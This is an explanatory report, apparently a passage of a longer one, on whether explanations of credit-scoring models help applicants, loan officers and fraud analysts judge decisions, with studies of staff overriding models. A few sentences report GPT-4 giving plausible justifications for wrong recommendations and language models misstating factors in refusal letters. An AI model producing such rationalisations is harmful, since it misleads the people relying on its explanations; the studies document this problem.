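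Two of the five decisions were correct. The lender approved an applicant with a clean record and refused one who had four recent debt collection accounts and was using 96% of her credit limit.

The other three were wrongful refusals. In the wrong-data case, the lender's message included a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In the single-factor case, the tree refused an applicant who earned £180,000 and used 11% of his credit limit, solely because he had one debt collection account. In the ignored-income case, the applicant earned £280,000, had one late payment and was using 80% of a £2,000 limit, and the tree did not use her income in its decision.

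The table gives the results for the data overview, followed by the difference in percentage points for each of the other explanations.

| | Data overview | Factor list | Combined table | Combined table with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
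| Single factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning were worse at recognising flaws in it. About 83% to 85% of people given explanations could identify the most important factor, compared with 67% of those given the data overview, which contained no information about importance. The people given explanations had not simply become more willing to accept refusals, because they challenged the wrong-data refusal at least as often as the data overview group.

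The overall ranking depends on the mix of cases. The factor list was 2 points better for wrong data, 6 points worse for the single-factor case and 11 points worse for ignored income, so it would help people catch more wrongful refusals only if wrong data caused more than 75% to 85% of them, depending on the mix of the other two errors. The experiment did not measure how common each error is at real lenders.

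In the question shown in its annex, the FCA asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone could answer "very confident" and still fail to notice a wrong decision. The gap between confidence and performance is real, but the confidence figures measure willingness to object more than belief in one's own accuracy.

### Why more detail made judgement worse

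One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses is that errors are harder to notice among more information. In the wrong-data case, the data overview had six rows, while the other explanations had only one, which contained the mistake. This could explain the 2-point improvement with the factor list and the combined table.

Their other hypothesis is that when people see how an algorithm decides, they check whether it followed its own logic and stop asking whether that logic makes sense. In the single-factor case, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts. The applicant had one, so the lender had applied the rule correctly, and a participant could easily conclude that the refusal was right.

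The best evidence for this comes from comparing the combined table with and without the rule, since everything else was the same. Adding the rule reduced correct judgements by 12 points in the single-factor case, 5 in the ignored-income case and 2 in the wrong-data case. It made no significant difference when the lender's decision was correct.

In the ignored-income case, the content of the messages could also account for part of the drop from the data overview to the other explanations. The data overview showed the applicant's £280,000 income beside an average of £43,166 for past applicants, which made the refusal look odd. The other explanations left income out because the tree had not used it. Participants could still find it in the profile, but the lender's message did not draw attention to it. This would not explain the further drop when the rule was added.

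If omission explains part of the result, a lender's letter could list the important factors and the main facts the model did not use. Belton and colleagues did not test such a letter.

### What counted as a mistake

Only the wrong-data case contained an error that participants could verify. In the other two wrongful refusals, Belton and colleagues called the decision wrong because it conflicted with their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. A lender might sensibly refuse someone who earns £280,000 but falls behind on a small credit card bill. Some participants who accepted that refusal may have understood the explanation but disagreed with the researchers' model.

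The experiment also had no group without an explanation, because Belton and colleagues reasoned that people could not usefully judge a decision they knew nothing about. But a British lender may refuse applicants without giving reasons, and the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations would leave those applicants better off.

The applicants were hypothetical, and three of the five decisions about them were wrong. Participants had read a warning about mistakes and could earn money for spotting them, so they were probably more alert than someone skimming a real refusal. But real applicants know their own finances better than participants knew the profiles they had just read, and have more reason to care. These differences could raise or lower the results, so the 82% is a poor guide to how often real applicants judge a decision correctly. The comparisons between explanations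 are more reliable because random assignment made the groups similar.

### Deciding whether to contest

An applicant who is considering a challenge has a different aim from the participants. They earned money for accepting a correct refusal, but she gains nothing by doing so. A challenge is worth making if

chance of reversal × value of the loan to her > cost of the challenge

Suppose a loan would save an applicant £300 compared with her next-best option, and challenging a rejection would take an hour of her time, which she values at £20. She should challenge it if the chance of success is above 20 / 300, or about 7%, even if she thinks the lender is probably right. The calculation changes if she would struggle to repay, because a successful challenge could leave her worse off.

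An applicant should first check the data for errors. She can easily spot a debt collection account that isn't hers by checking her own records, and at least 92% of participants challenged that error whichever explanation they had. If the data are correct, she should consider what the explanation leaves out, such as a high income or a debt she has since repaid. Neither a list of the main factors nor a set of American reason codes will prompt her to do this.

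Applicants who notice a mistake may also need to give the right reason for their objection. In the experiment, the lender promised to reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, and participants who challenged a decision chose their reason from a list. Among those who challenged the ignored-income refusal, 61% of people with the data overview correctly chose that the algorithm had not considered an important piece of information, compared with 41% of people with the factor list. Multiplying these shares by the proportions who challenged shows that about 31% of everyone with the data overview both objected and gave the right reason, compared with about 16% of everyone with the factor list.

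When the data was wrong, about 76% of people shown the factor list both objected and gave the right reason, compared with about 64% of those shown the data overview. In the single-factor case, most people who challenged the decision chose missing information as the reason, and only 19% or fewer chose too much reliance on a single fact. The two complaints are nearly the same, so a sensible reviewer would accept either.

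Applicants may also not realise that a person can look at their case. Every message said that the tool did not make decisions on its own but helped credit card officers find riskier applications. Even so, only 46% of people who saw the data overview chose the correct description of the process, and the share was 12 percentage points lower among those who also saw the rule. One of the wrong answers also mentioned manual review, so fewer people missed the officer's role than these figures suggest.

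Many people who dislike a decision never contest it. In *A Macromarketing Analysis of Algorithmic Capitalism*, Lajante, Jacobson and Hamam (2026) identified four ways that vulnerable consumers cope with AI credit scoring: compliance, resistance, avoidance and disengagement. A lender that judges acceptance by the number of complaints would hear from some people who resist, but would probably count people who comply reluctantly as satisfied and miss those who have stopped applying.

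## Whether explanations help staff judge a model's output

In the FCA's experiment, people who saw more of an algorithm's reasoning were worse at recognising a wrongful refusal. Loan officers and fraud analysts may do better, because they know the work, can ask for more documents and often have the authority to override the model. An explanation improves their decisions if it leads them to override more of the model's mistakes and fewer of its correct recommendations. Explanations improved decisions in field experiments on lending, but tests on fraud analysts found little or no benefit.

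### Disagreeing at the right time

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan officers and an algorithm evaluated applications together. The researchers varied how much information the officers had about each applicant and whether they saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. The paper is part of a journal's special issue that closed to submissions in December 2022, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, so the algorithm probably dates from 2022 or earlier.

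Officers and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, with limited or rich information and with or without the rationale. The algorithm was highly accurate, and officers were usually right to follow it. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the improvement came from a fairly small set of cases in which officers corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

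Officers who saw the rationale did not override the algorithm much more often than other officers, but they were better at choosing when to do so. As in the earlier example of officers who followed a model equally often, accuracy depends on which recommendations they override, so a bank that only counted overrides would miss the improvement.

Wang and colleagues also found that too much disagreement with the model made decisions worse. One likely reason is that an officer who starts by overriding the clearest mistakes improves decisions at first, but the model is more likely to be right in the less obvious cases she turns to next. Once the chance that it is wrong falls below half, further overrides do more harm than good on average.

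Officers did best when they responded to signs that the algorithm was contradicting itself. For example, a rationale might support a refusal mainly with facts that look favourable, such as a steady job and a small loan. Such inconsistencies led officers to disagree more often, and to do so when the algorithm was wrong. Officers also disagreed when their general way of making decisions differed from the algorithm's, but this did not lead to better decisions. An officer who overrides a model because she gives income more weight than it does is therefore unlikely to improve on it.

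An odd-looking rationale is a reason to check the file, but it doesn't prove the model's output is wrong. The model for the old German credit data, for example, really did count a "critical" credit history in an applicant's favour. An apparent contradiction can also come from the explanation method rather than the model.

The officers' corrections also changed the mix of errors. Lenders can approve someone who later defaults, or refuse someone who would have repaid. Lu told ASU News that well-targeted disagreement reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. Even a small increase in bad approvals could matter. With the invented figures used earlier, where a repaid loan earns £900 and a bad one loses £5,100, a lender would have to correct six wrongful refusals to offset one extra bad approval.

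### More data and an explanation together

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested a similar arrangement in a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Some loan officers saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 70, including online shopping, phone use and how often the applicant visited shopping malls or hospitals. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives these default rates for decisions based on the larger set of data:

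| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Loan officers alone | 10.6% |
| Algorithm alone | 5.2% |
| Loan officers who saw the algorithm's explanations | 3.1% |

Officers who had only the extra data or only the explanations did not improve on the algorithm's decisions. Lu and Zhang think having both made officers reconsider cases they would otherwise have decided by habit. In their account, an explanation drew officers' attention to an unfamiliar factor, which they connected with other facts they had overlooked, and some of those facts helped them correct the algorithm's mistake.

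A default rate covers only the loans a lender makes, so it can fall because the lender has become stricter. Suppose an algorithm approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 5.2% of them default, while officers approve 400 and 3.1% default. The officers have 19 fewer bad loans, but they also turn away about 181 more people who would have repaid. The three rates in the table can't show whether anything like this happened. Wang and colleagues' results on wrongful refusals are more informative here.

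The two papers' findings also differ on when people help. Wang and colleagues found a benefit in every combination, whereas Lu and Zhang found one only when officers had both rich data and explanations. Because Zhang and Lu worked on both papers and the designs are similar, the papers provide less independent support for explanations than two unrelated experiments would. In both, though, officers used explanations well when they had other information to compare them with.

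### Fraud analysts and the score

Fraud analysts make a related judgement when they decide whether to block a suspicious payment. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) gave professional analysts real transactions to review in three stages. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also a fraud model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which traces how a prediction changes along the branches of decision trees.

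All three explanation methods made the analysts more accurate than they were with the data and score alone. But the analysts were most accurate, and slowest, in the first stage, when they saw only the data. Without that stage, the explanations would have looked like a success, but they seem to have made up for only part of the harm from showing the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a task closer to the analysts' real work, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They found no evidence that any of the three methods improved on the information analysts already had. The two experiments used very few analysts, so they could have missed a small benefit. But they do show that changing a test's design can reverse its conclusion, even with the same explanation methods.

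Analysts who see only the data have to work out for themselves whether a payment is suspicious. Analysts who are also shown a score get an answer before they have done this, and a list of contributing factors may help them justify that answer more than question it. This would explain why decisions were faster but less accurate, although the experiment did not test this possibility directly.

### Who knows more

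Experiments in other fields suggest that the benefit of combining people with AI depends heavily on which does better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was more accurate. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

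This is an average across very different tasks, and the standard is demanding. People with AI usually did better than people without it, but a bank could have done better still by leaving the decision to the AI. The officers studied by Wang and colleagues are an exception because they improved on an algorithm that was already highly accurate.

A person who is less accurate than a model can still improve on its output if she has information that the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more to an AI's recommendations when they had collected and used more soft information. An explanation could help officers find such information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that loan officers treat striking figures in a file as red flags and use them to decide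 where to look for soft information. If a model's explanation points to a sudden fall in income, for example, an officer can phone the applicant to ask about it.

Staff also have to recognise when they have information that the model lacks. The introduction to the special issue describes three experiments in which Balakrishnan and others asked people to predict demand. They found that people tend to combine their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they have extra information. A loan officer who did this might always give equal weight to the model's estimate of an applicant's chance of default and her own, even when she had relevant information that the model lacked.

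| | Model's estimate | Officer's estimate | Average | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has read the same form as the model | 16% | 8% | 12% | Approve |
| She has learned by phone that the applicant is about to lose his job | 10% | 18% | 14% | Approve |

She should have followed the model in the first case, because she had no information that it lacked. In the second, she did have such information, so she should have relied on her own estimate and refused. Because she used the same weights both times, she relied on the model too little in the first case and too much in the second.

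Balakrishnan and others reduced this problem by telling people which inputs the algorithm used. A list of inputs is much less than an explanation of each decision, and a lender could print it on a single page. An officer who knows that the model has no data on job changes can tell at once that her phone call matters. She can't learn this from a Shapley value for income, because Shapley values cover only what is in the model.

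### A yes or no instead of a score

Staff who have no information that the model lacks may do better when told less about its output. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this in October and November 2024 with 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, who had 12 years of experience on average. Each judged real applications to the lender Home Credit, simplified to show facts such as income, loan size, time in the current job and three outside credit scores.

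The researchers trained an AI model on Home Credit's records of about 300,000 applicants. The model used all the information the participants saw, plus some they didn't. After ten practice decisions, each participant made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order, and earned $0.10 for each correct one. A correct decision meant approving someone who had repaid on time or refusing someone who had not.

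| What participants saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 68% |
| The AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI 82% of the time. Compared with no AI, a plain yes or no split at the 50% mark helped participants significantly, but the full estimate did not. Participants also decided about 7% faster with the yes or no than with the full estimate.

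Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to participants giving too much weight to their own reading of the application. Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance of repayment, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An officer thinks the application looks weak and halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance, so she refuses. But the AI has already taken the same weaknesses into account, so she has counted them twice. Now suppose she learns only that the estimate is above 50%, and that applicants in this group repay 80% of the time on average. She starts with odds of 4 to 1 and halves them to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. She still counts the weaknesses twice, but she approves the application.

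A yes or no is more opaque than a score, so staff here made better decisions with less insight into the model. But a yes or no would be a poor choice for an officer who has soft information. If her phone call gives her good reason to halve the odds of repayment, she needs to know whether the model's estimate was 51% or 95%. The 50% cutoff also suits the experiment better than a bank, because participants earned the same amount for either kind of correct decision. A lender that loses much more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would need a higher cutoff.

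When participants could choose, 69 chose the full estimate, 45 chose a yes or no, and 35 chose no AI. Those with less industry experience did worse on their own but gained more from the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated from their data that choosing the best signal for each person would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points.

Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) designed a second trial, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test that prediction. They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors and measure how each responded to different signals. In the second stage, due to run from 15 May to 14 June 2025, half would get a threshold chosen for them personally, a quarter the general 50% threshold, and a quarter whichever signal had worked best overall. The registry entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, lists no results, so the 2.5 points remain a prediction.

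### Explanations that change how staff think

An explanation can also change how someone judges later cases. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) compared people who made decisions without predictions, with unexplained predictions, or with predictions and the factors behind them. Laypeople played an investment game, and property professionals estimated asking prices for real German apartments.

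Explanations changed how much weight people gave to different facts and how they thought those facts were connected. These changes carried over to related tasks. People also more readily changed their beliefs in ways that fitted what they already thought, so misconceptions could persist and even grow. An underwriter who already distrusts self-employed applicants might learn from an explanation that supports her view but dismiss one that doesn't.

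For a bank, this could weaken the case for human review. A second opinion is useful partly because it goes wrong in different places. If an officer and a model are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates gives an error variance of

(1 + ρ) / 2 × (error variance of either alone)

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are unrelated, but reduces it by only 10% when their correlation is 0.8. Officers who learn to think like the model might therefore become more accurate on their own while contributing less as reviewers. Bauer and colleagues did not measure this. To find out, a bank would need to follow its staff for months, which it could do by occasionally asking them to judge a sample of files without the model's output.

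### Plausible explanations from language models

Language models make it easy to add a written explanation to every recommendation. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations help people judge another model's advice. Online participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend. They saw recommendations from conventional models that were right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. Some also read GPT-4's comments on how each fact about the person might have contributed to the recommendation, either all at once or one at a time.

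Neither version significantly improved accuracy. GPT-4 had no access to the models' workings, and the researchers had asked it how each fact could support the recommendation. It would therefore supply arguments for wrong recommendations as well as right ones, and about a quarter of the recommendations on income were wrong.

Li and colleagues then used data on how people had reacted to the comments to choose which ones to show and when to stop. Participants who saw this selection read fewer comments, were more accurate and followed fewer wrong recommendations. The participants were laypeople and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the results may not carry over to bank staff using a current one. A newer model would write more convincing comments, but unless it had access to the scoring model's workings, the reasons it gave would still be guesses.

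Giving the language model the Shapley values would solve that problem, but the model could then misstate them. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models writing refusal letters can turn a factor that had helped an applicant into a plausible reason for refusal. In a note to a loan officer, the same error would remove the kind of contradiction that helped officers catch mistakes in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A table of factors with plus and minus signs is less pleasant to read, but an officer can see contradictions in it.

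### Staff who would rather not know

Explanations help only if staff read them. *Preference for Explainable AI*, by Chan, reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, with the help of an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI marked down women or non-white borrowers. They avoided explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details.

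Chan regards this as wilful ignorance, because participants could follow profitable advice more comfortably without knowing its basis. If a lender makes explanations optional and pays its officers according to repayment, the officers may seldom open the explanations most likely to make them object.

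## What happens to loans when staff override the model

A loan officer who may override a model can correct its mistakes or add her own, whether or not she has seen the model's reasons. In the earlier example, the model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. Suppose an officer overrides it on 50. If 30 of those overrides correct errors and 20 replace correct recommendations, the lender gets 910 decisions right. If only 20 correct errors, it gets 890 right. An officer who picked her 50 cases at random would correct only about five errors, and she needs to correct 25 to match the model's 900.

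*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier evidence that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage.

### Accuracy and profit

A default costs a lender more than a repaid loan earns, so overrides can make lending decisions more accurate and still lose money. If a default costs five times the profit on a repaid loan, approving an applicant the model would refuse is profitable on average only if her chance of repaying is above five in six, or about 83%. Suppose an officer overrides the model to approve 50 such applicants, and 30 of them repay. The officer makes 10 more correct decisions than the model would have, but the lender earns the profit on 30 loans and loses the equivalent of the profit on 100. At least 42 of the 50 would have to repay for the lender to make money.

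Overrides in the other direction need a much lower success rate. Refusing an applicant whom the model would approve is profitable if her chance of default is above one in six. If 10 of 50 such applicants would have defaulted, the lender avoids 50 units of loss and gives up 40 units of profit. It gains 10 units overall, even though 40 of the 50 overrides turned away someone who would have repaid. A bank that judged its officers by accuracy alone would reward the generous officer and criticise the cautious one, although the cautious one made it more money.

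### Automated and human underwriting

Full automation removes good overrides along with bad ones. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared full automation with human underwriting at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which introduced an automated system in 2013. The lender randomly sent each application to the machine or to a human underwriter, with equal probability. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

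Both figures are relative. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported a profit rate of 26.4% on human-underwritten loans and 2.7 percentage points more on machine-underwritten loans. The default rate on the machine's loans was 1.6 points lower, which implies a default rate of roughly 24% for the human underwriters. The machine's loans also carried interest rates 0.44 points higher, so its results did not come simply from attracting better borrowers with cheaper loans.

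In the experiment reported in *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones, although people often expect human judgement to help most in difficult cases. Jansen and colleagues defined a complex loan as one whose outcome is hard to predict from the data, so complex loans were difficult for the machine too.

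The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. They competed with other lenders for each loan, but their employer required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters therefore had reason to favour risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. In that range, the borrowers they approved had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans, and its profit advantage was 7.5 points instead of 2.7.

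This experiment compared two ways of deciding, so it can't show what the underwriters would have added to the machine's recommendations.

### How loan officers use the data in a file

Liu gives a more detailed account of where officers go wrong, using more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender between 2011 and 2015, when it had no algorithm to rate borrowers. The lender assigned applications to officers at random and charged all borrowers about the same interest rate, so an officer's main decision after approving a loan was how much to lend.

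In a 2020 version of the paper, Liu trained one model to predict repayment and a separate model for each officer to imitate how she used the data. The repayment model drew on 147 coded facts about the borrower, while the officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also tended to weigh each fact separately. Simple weighted sums explained 83% to 92% of the variation in the models of their decisions, but only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. The rest came largely from how facts combined, such as education mattering more in one industry than in another.

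Officers overreacted to striking bad news, such as a large fall in cash flow. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one such extreme figure, compared with 15.8% of those who did not default. If 15% of all borrowers default, the risk of default is about 24% for a borrower with an extreme figure and about 13% for one without. An extreme figure is therefore a useful warning, but most borrowers who have one still repay, and officers lent them too little, judged by the repayment model. More experienced officers were no less prone to this error.

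To estimate the cost, Liu simulated reassigning the loan sizes that officers had approved each month, with the largest going to the borrowers the model ranked safest. This would have raised the profit rate from 15.6% to 21.5%, an increase of 38%, though no borrower actually received a reassigned loan. A model that could only add up weighted facts would have earned 13.5%, less than the officers did.

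Officers were better at finding information that the data did not contain. Liu used the part of each decision that the coded data could not explain as a measure of soft information, and this part predicted repayment. It did so best for borrowers with extreme figures, whose files officers spent 13% more time on.

Liu then trained a model only on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. It made better decisions than the officers or the original model, probably because it gave more weight to coded facts that correlate with what these officers learned by phone. A lender could therefore get some of the benefit of its officers' judgement without letting them override the model, as long as some officers still interviewed borrowers.

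### When conditions change

A model trained on past loans may do badly once borrowers' circumstances change. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tested this on American car loans made before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Lenders did not choose at random which applications to automate, so Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender's share of automated decisions jumped. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are otherwise similar, so Khoei could compare their loans.

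Before the pandemic, car loans underwritten by humans and by algorithms defaulted at similar rates. After it began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on human-underwritten loans. Human underwriters made smaller, shorter loans and lent less relative to the car's value. Khoei argues that they did so because they anticipated layoffs and distrusted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. Interest rates on automated loans also rose, which may itself have pushed some borrowers into default.

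These comparisons cover borrowers with fairly high credit scores, for whom Jansen and colleagues had also found little difference in normal times. Khoei also compared whole lenders and found that defaults rose more at those that had automated everything, mainly among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. That comparison is weaker because the lenders may have differed in other ways.

Lenders that used both models and human underwriters moved only a small number of applications from the models to the underwriters during the pandemic. The underwriters were already busy, and hiring more took time. A lender that lets most of its underwriters go while its model is doing well may be unable to replace them when it needs them.

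### Letting lenders adjust a credit limit

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when people get more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders in their experiment were companies that supply goods and let customers pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit based on that prediction.

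On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider on their screens, set to the recommended limit. They could move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. Neither group knew about the experiment, and the researchers followed both from October 2018 to February 2019.

Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent, depending on their employers' rules. Across the sample, the credit lenders extended differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%. The slider widened the gap by a further 18%. It also changed the limit in the official credit report, which many lenders needed for their own approval paperwork. The experiment therefore compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had only some.

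The share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more at the lenders with the slider than at the other lenders, and fewer of their debts went to collection agencies. They did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Since payments still improved, they had probably found customers whom the model underrated.

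The improvement came from private companies that had no accounts on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Costello and colleagues call these companies very opaque, meaning that outsiders know little about them. The two groups of lenders did about equally well with public companies and with private ones that used social media. Both groups used the same neural network, and the researchers did not vary how much the lenders knew about its workings. The experiment is therefore about whether people have information that the model lacks, not about whether they accept a model they can't understand.

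Discretion led to more late payments from customers who had many other suppliers. But total orders also grew by 68% more for lenders with the slider than for lenders without it. A supplier may accept slower payment to win a sale, whereas the model predicts only whether the customer will pay on time. An override that looks like a mistake in the credit records could therefore be a sensible business decision. The order figures do not identify individual customers, so it is unclear whether the extra sales came from the customers who paid late.

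The researchers observed only two months of results after the change. They counted a payment as late once it was a day overdue, which is much milder than a default on a bank loan. They did not register in advance which types of customer they would compare, although they based the comparisons on earlier theory. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### A lender that brought its officers back

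Chen and colleagues studied more recent loans and could see both the model's recommendation and the officer's decision for each one. The lender, in Zhejiang, China, relied on loan officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, which limited how far the model could raise rates to offset high risk. The company also wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information seemed more important.

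The company's gradient boosting model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, along with an amount, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and records her reasons.

The April 2026 paper covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also gave more generous terms than the model recommended. They approved 161,846 yuan on average, while the model recommended 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and allowed 25 months for repayment instead of 17.

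### Putting a price on an override

For each loan, Chen and colleagues calculated

profit = present value of payments and recoveries − amount lent

officer's contribution = (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the model's terms) / amount lent

Nobody can observe what the lender would have earned on the model's terms, so the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn credit in proportion to her limit and repaid it in the same pattern. In their example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender made 5,933. With half the limit, she would have drawn 50,000, and the lender would have made 3,491 at the higher rate. The officer's changes therefore earned the lender an extra 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

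This measure favours officers who lend more. The officer's loan earned 5.9% of the amount lent and the model's would have earned 7.0%, so hers earned more money only because it was twice as large. The calculation leaves out what the lender could have earned by lending the extra 50,000 yuan to someone else. Across all the loans, differences in the amount lent explain far more of the officers' contribution than differences in interest rate or term.

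On average, the lender earned 13,153 yuan per loan, 1,044 more than the estimate for the model's terms. Measured as a share of each loan, the officers added an average of 0.209% before their pay, or about 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000. They reduced the profit on 43% of the loans, and their largest losses were bigger than their largest gains.

### Soft information, personal ties and fatigue

The table shows how much the officers' contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent, changed when a loan had a particular feature. It also splits the year at 1 July 2024, when the lender changed how it evaluated officers.

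| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment on support from family | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
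| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application from a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested data the model already had | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approved during the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approved around a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

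Officers' comments sometimes contained specific soft information that even a model with 20,000 variables is unlikely to include. One officer noted that a borrower expected to settle a legal dispute within two months, after which the business would have cash coming in. Another wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to help.

Personal ties had the opposite effect. Officers contributed a percentage point less on loans to borrowers from their own home province, which suggests that they were too lenient, even though they might have known more about these borrowers. In remote areas, the problem was supervision, because officers seldom make the long trip to check on the company's local staff, who help applicants prepare their applications.

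Chen and colleagues think algorithm aversion explains the results for borrowers with other loans and for officers who asked for data the model already had. They reason that the model handles complicated cases and processes standard documents better than people do, so an officer who still departs from it must be giving it too little weight. One officer told them that people with ten years' experience had better judgement than the model.

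But neither measure shows what officers thought of the model. An officer may ask for a bank statement to check something the borrower told her. Borrowers with several loans may be harder to assess. Underwriters in the American car loan experiment also did worse on complex cases, with no sign that they disliked algorithms. When the researchers analysed all twelve features together, the effect of requesting data could have been due to chance. The effect of having other loans remained large, but it is better evidence that officers misjudge complicated debts than that they dislike algorithms.

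The busiest hours were 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m. The researchers attribute the poorer results in those hours and around holidays to mental fatigue. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

### Paying officers for quality

Until July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and officers had reason to focus on how many loans they approved. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

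Soft information then became more valuable, especially comments on family support and business prospects. The losses linked to shared origins and remote areas shrank. But officers lost more on borrowers with other loans, and the busiest hours, which had shown no effect in the first half of the year, now had a clear one. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once their pay depended more on the quality of their decisions, and that the extra care tired them. If so, making staff responsible for bad loans leads them to use their own knowledge better, but also to trust their own judgement where the model is more accurate.

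Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues also did worse after the change. Half of their evaluation still depended on the number of approvals, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time.

This comparison has no control group. At about the same time, the lender separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, which could also have reduced favouritism. Competition and the mix of borrowers may also have changed during the year.

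### What the records leave out

The estimates depend on the assumption that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the model's terms. Liu, discussing Chen and colleagues' paper, calls this its most troubling assumption. Suppose the model recommends a small loan, the officer grants a large one, and the borrower defaults because she can't afford the payments. The calculation counts a default on the smaller loan too, so it understates the harm the officer did.

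The difficulty is greater for the 61% of loans that the model would have refused. The researchers assume that the lender would instead have lent this money to other people at the previous month's average interest rate, but they give these hypothetical borrowers the repayment record of the person the officer approved. If that person defaulted, the estimate for the model includes the default, even though the model had recommended refusing the loan.

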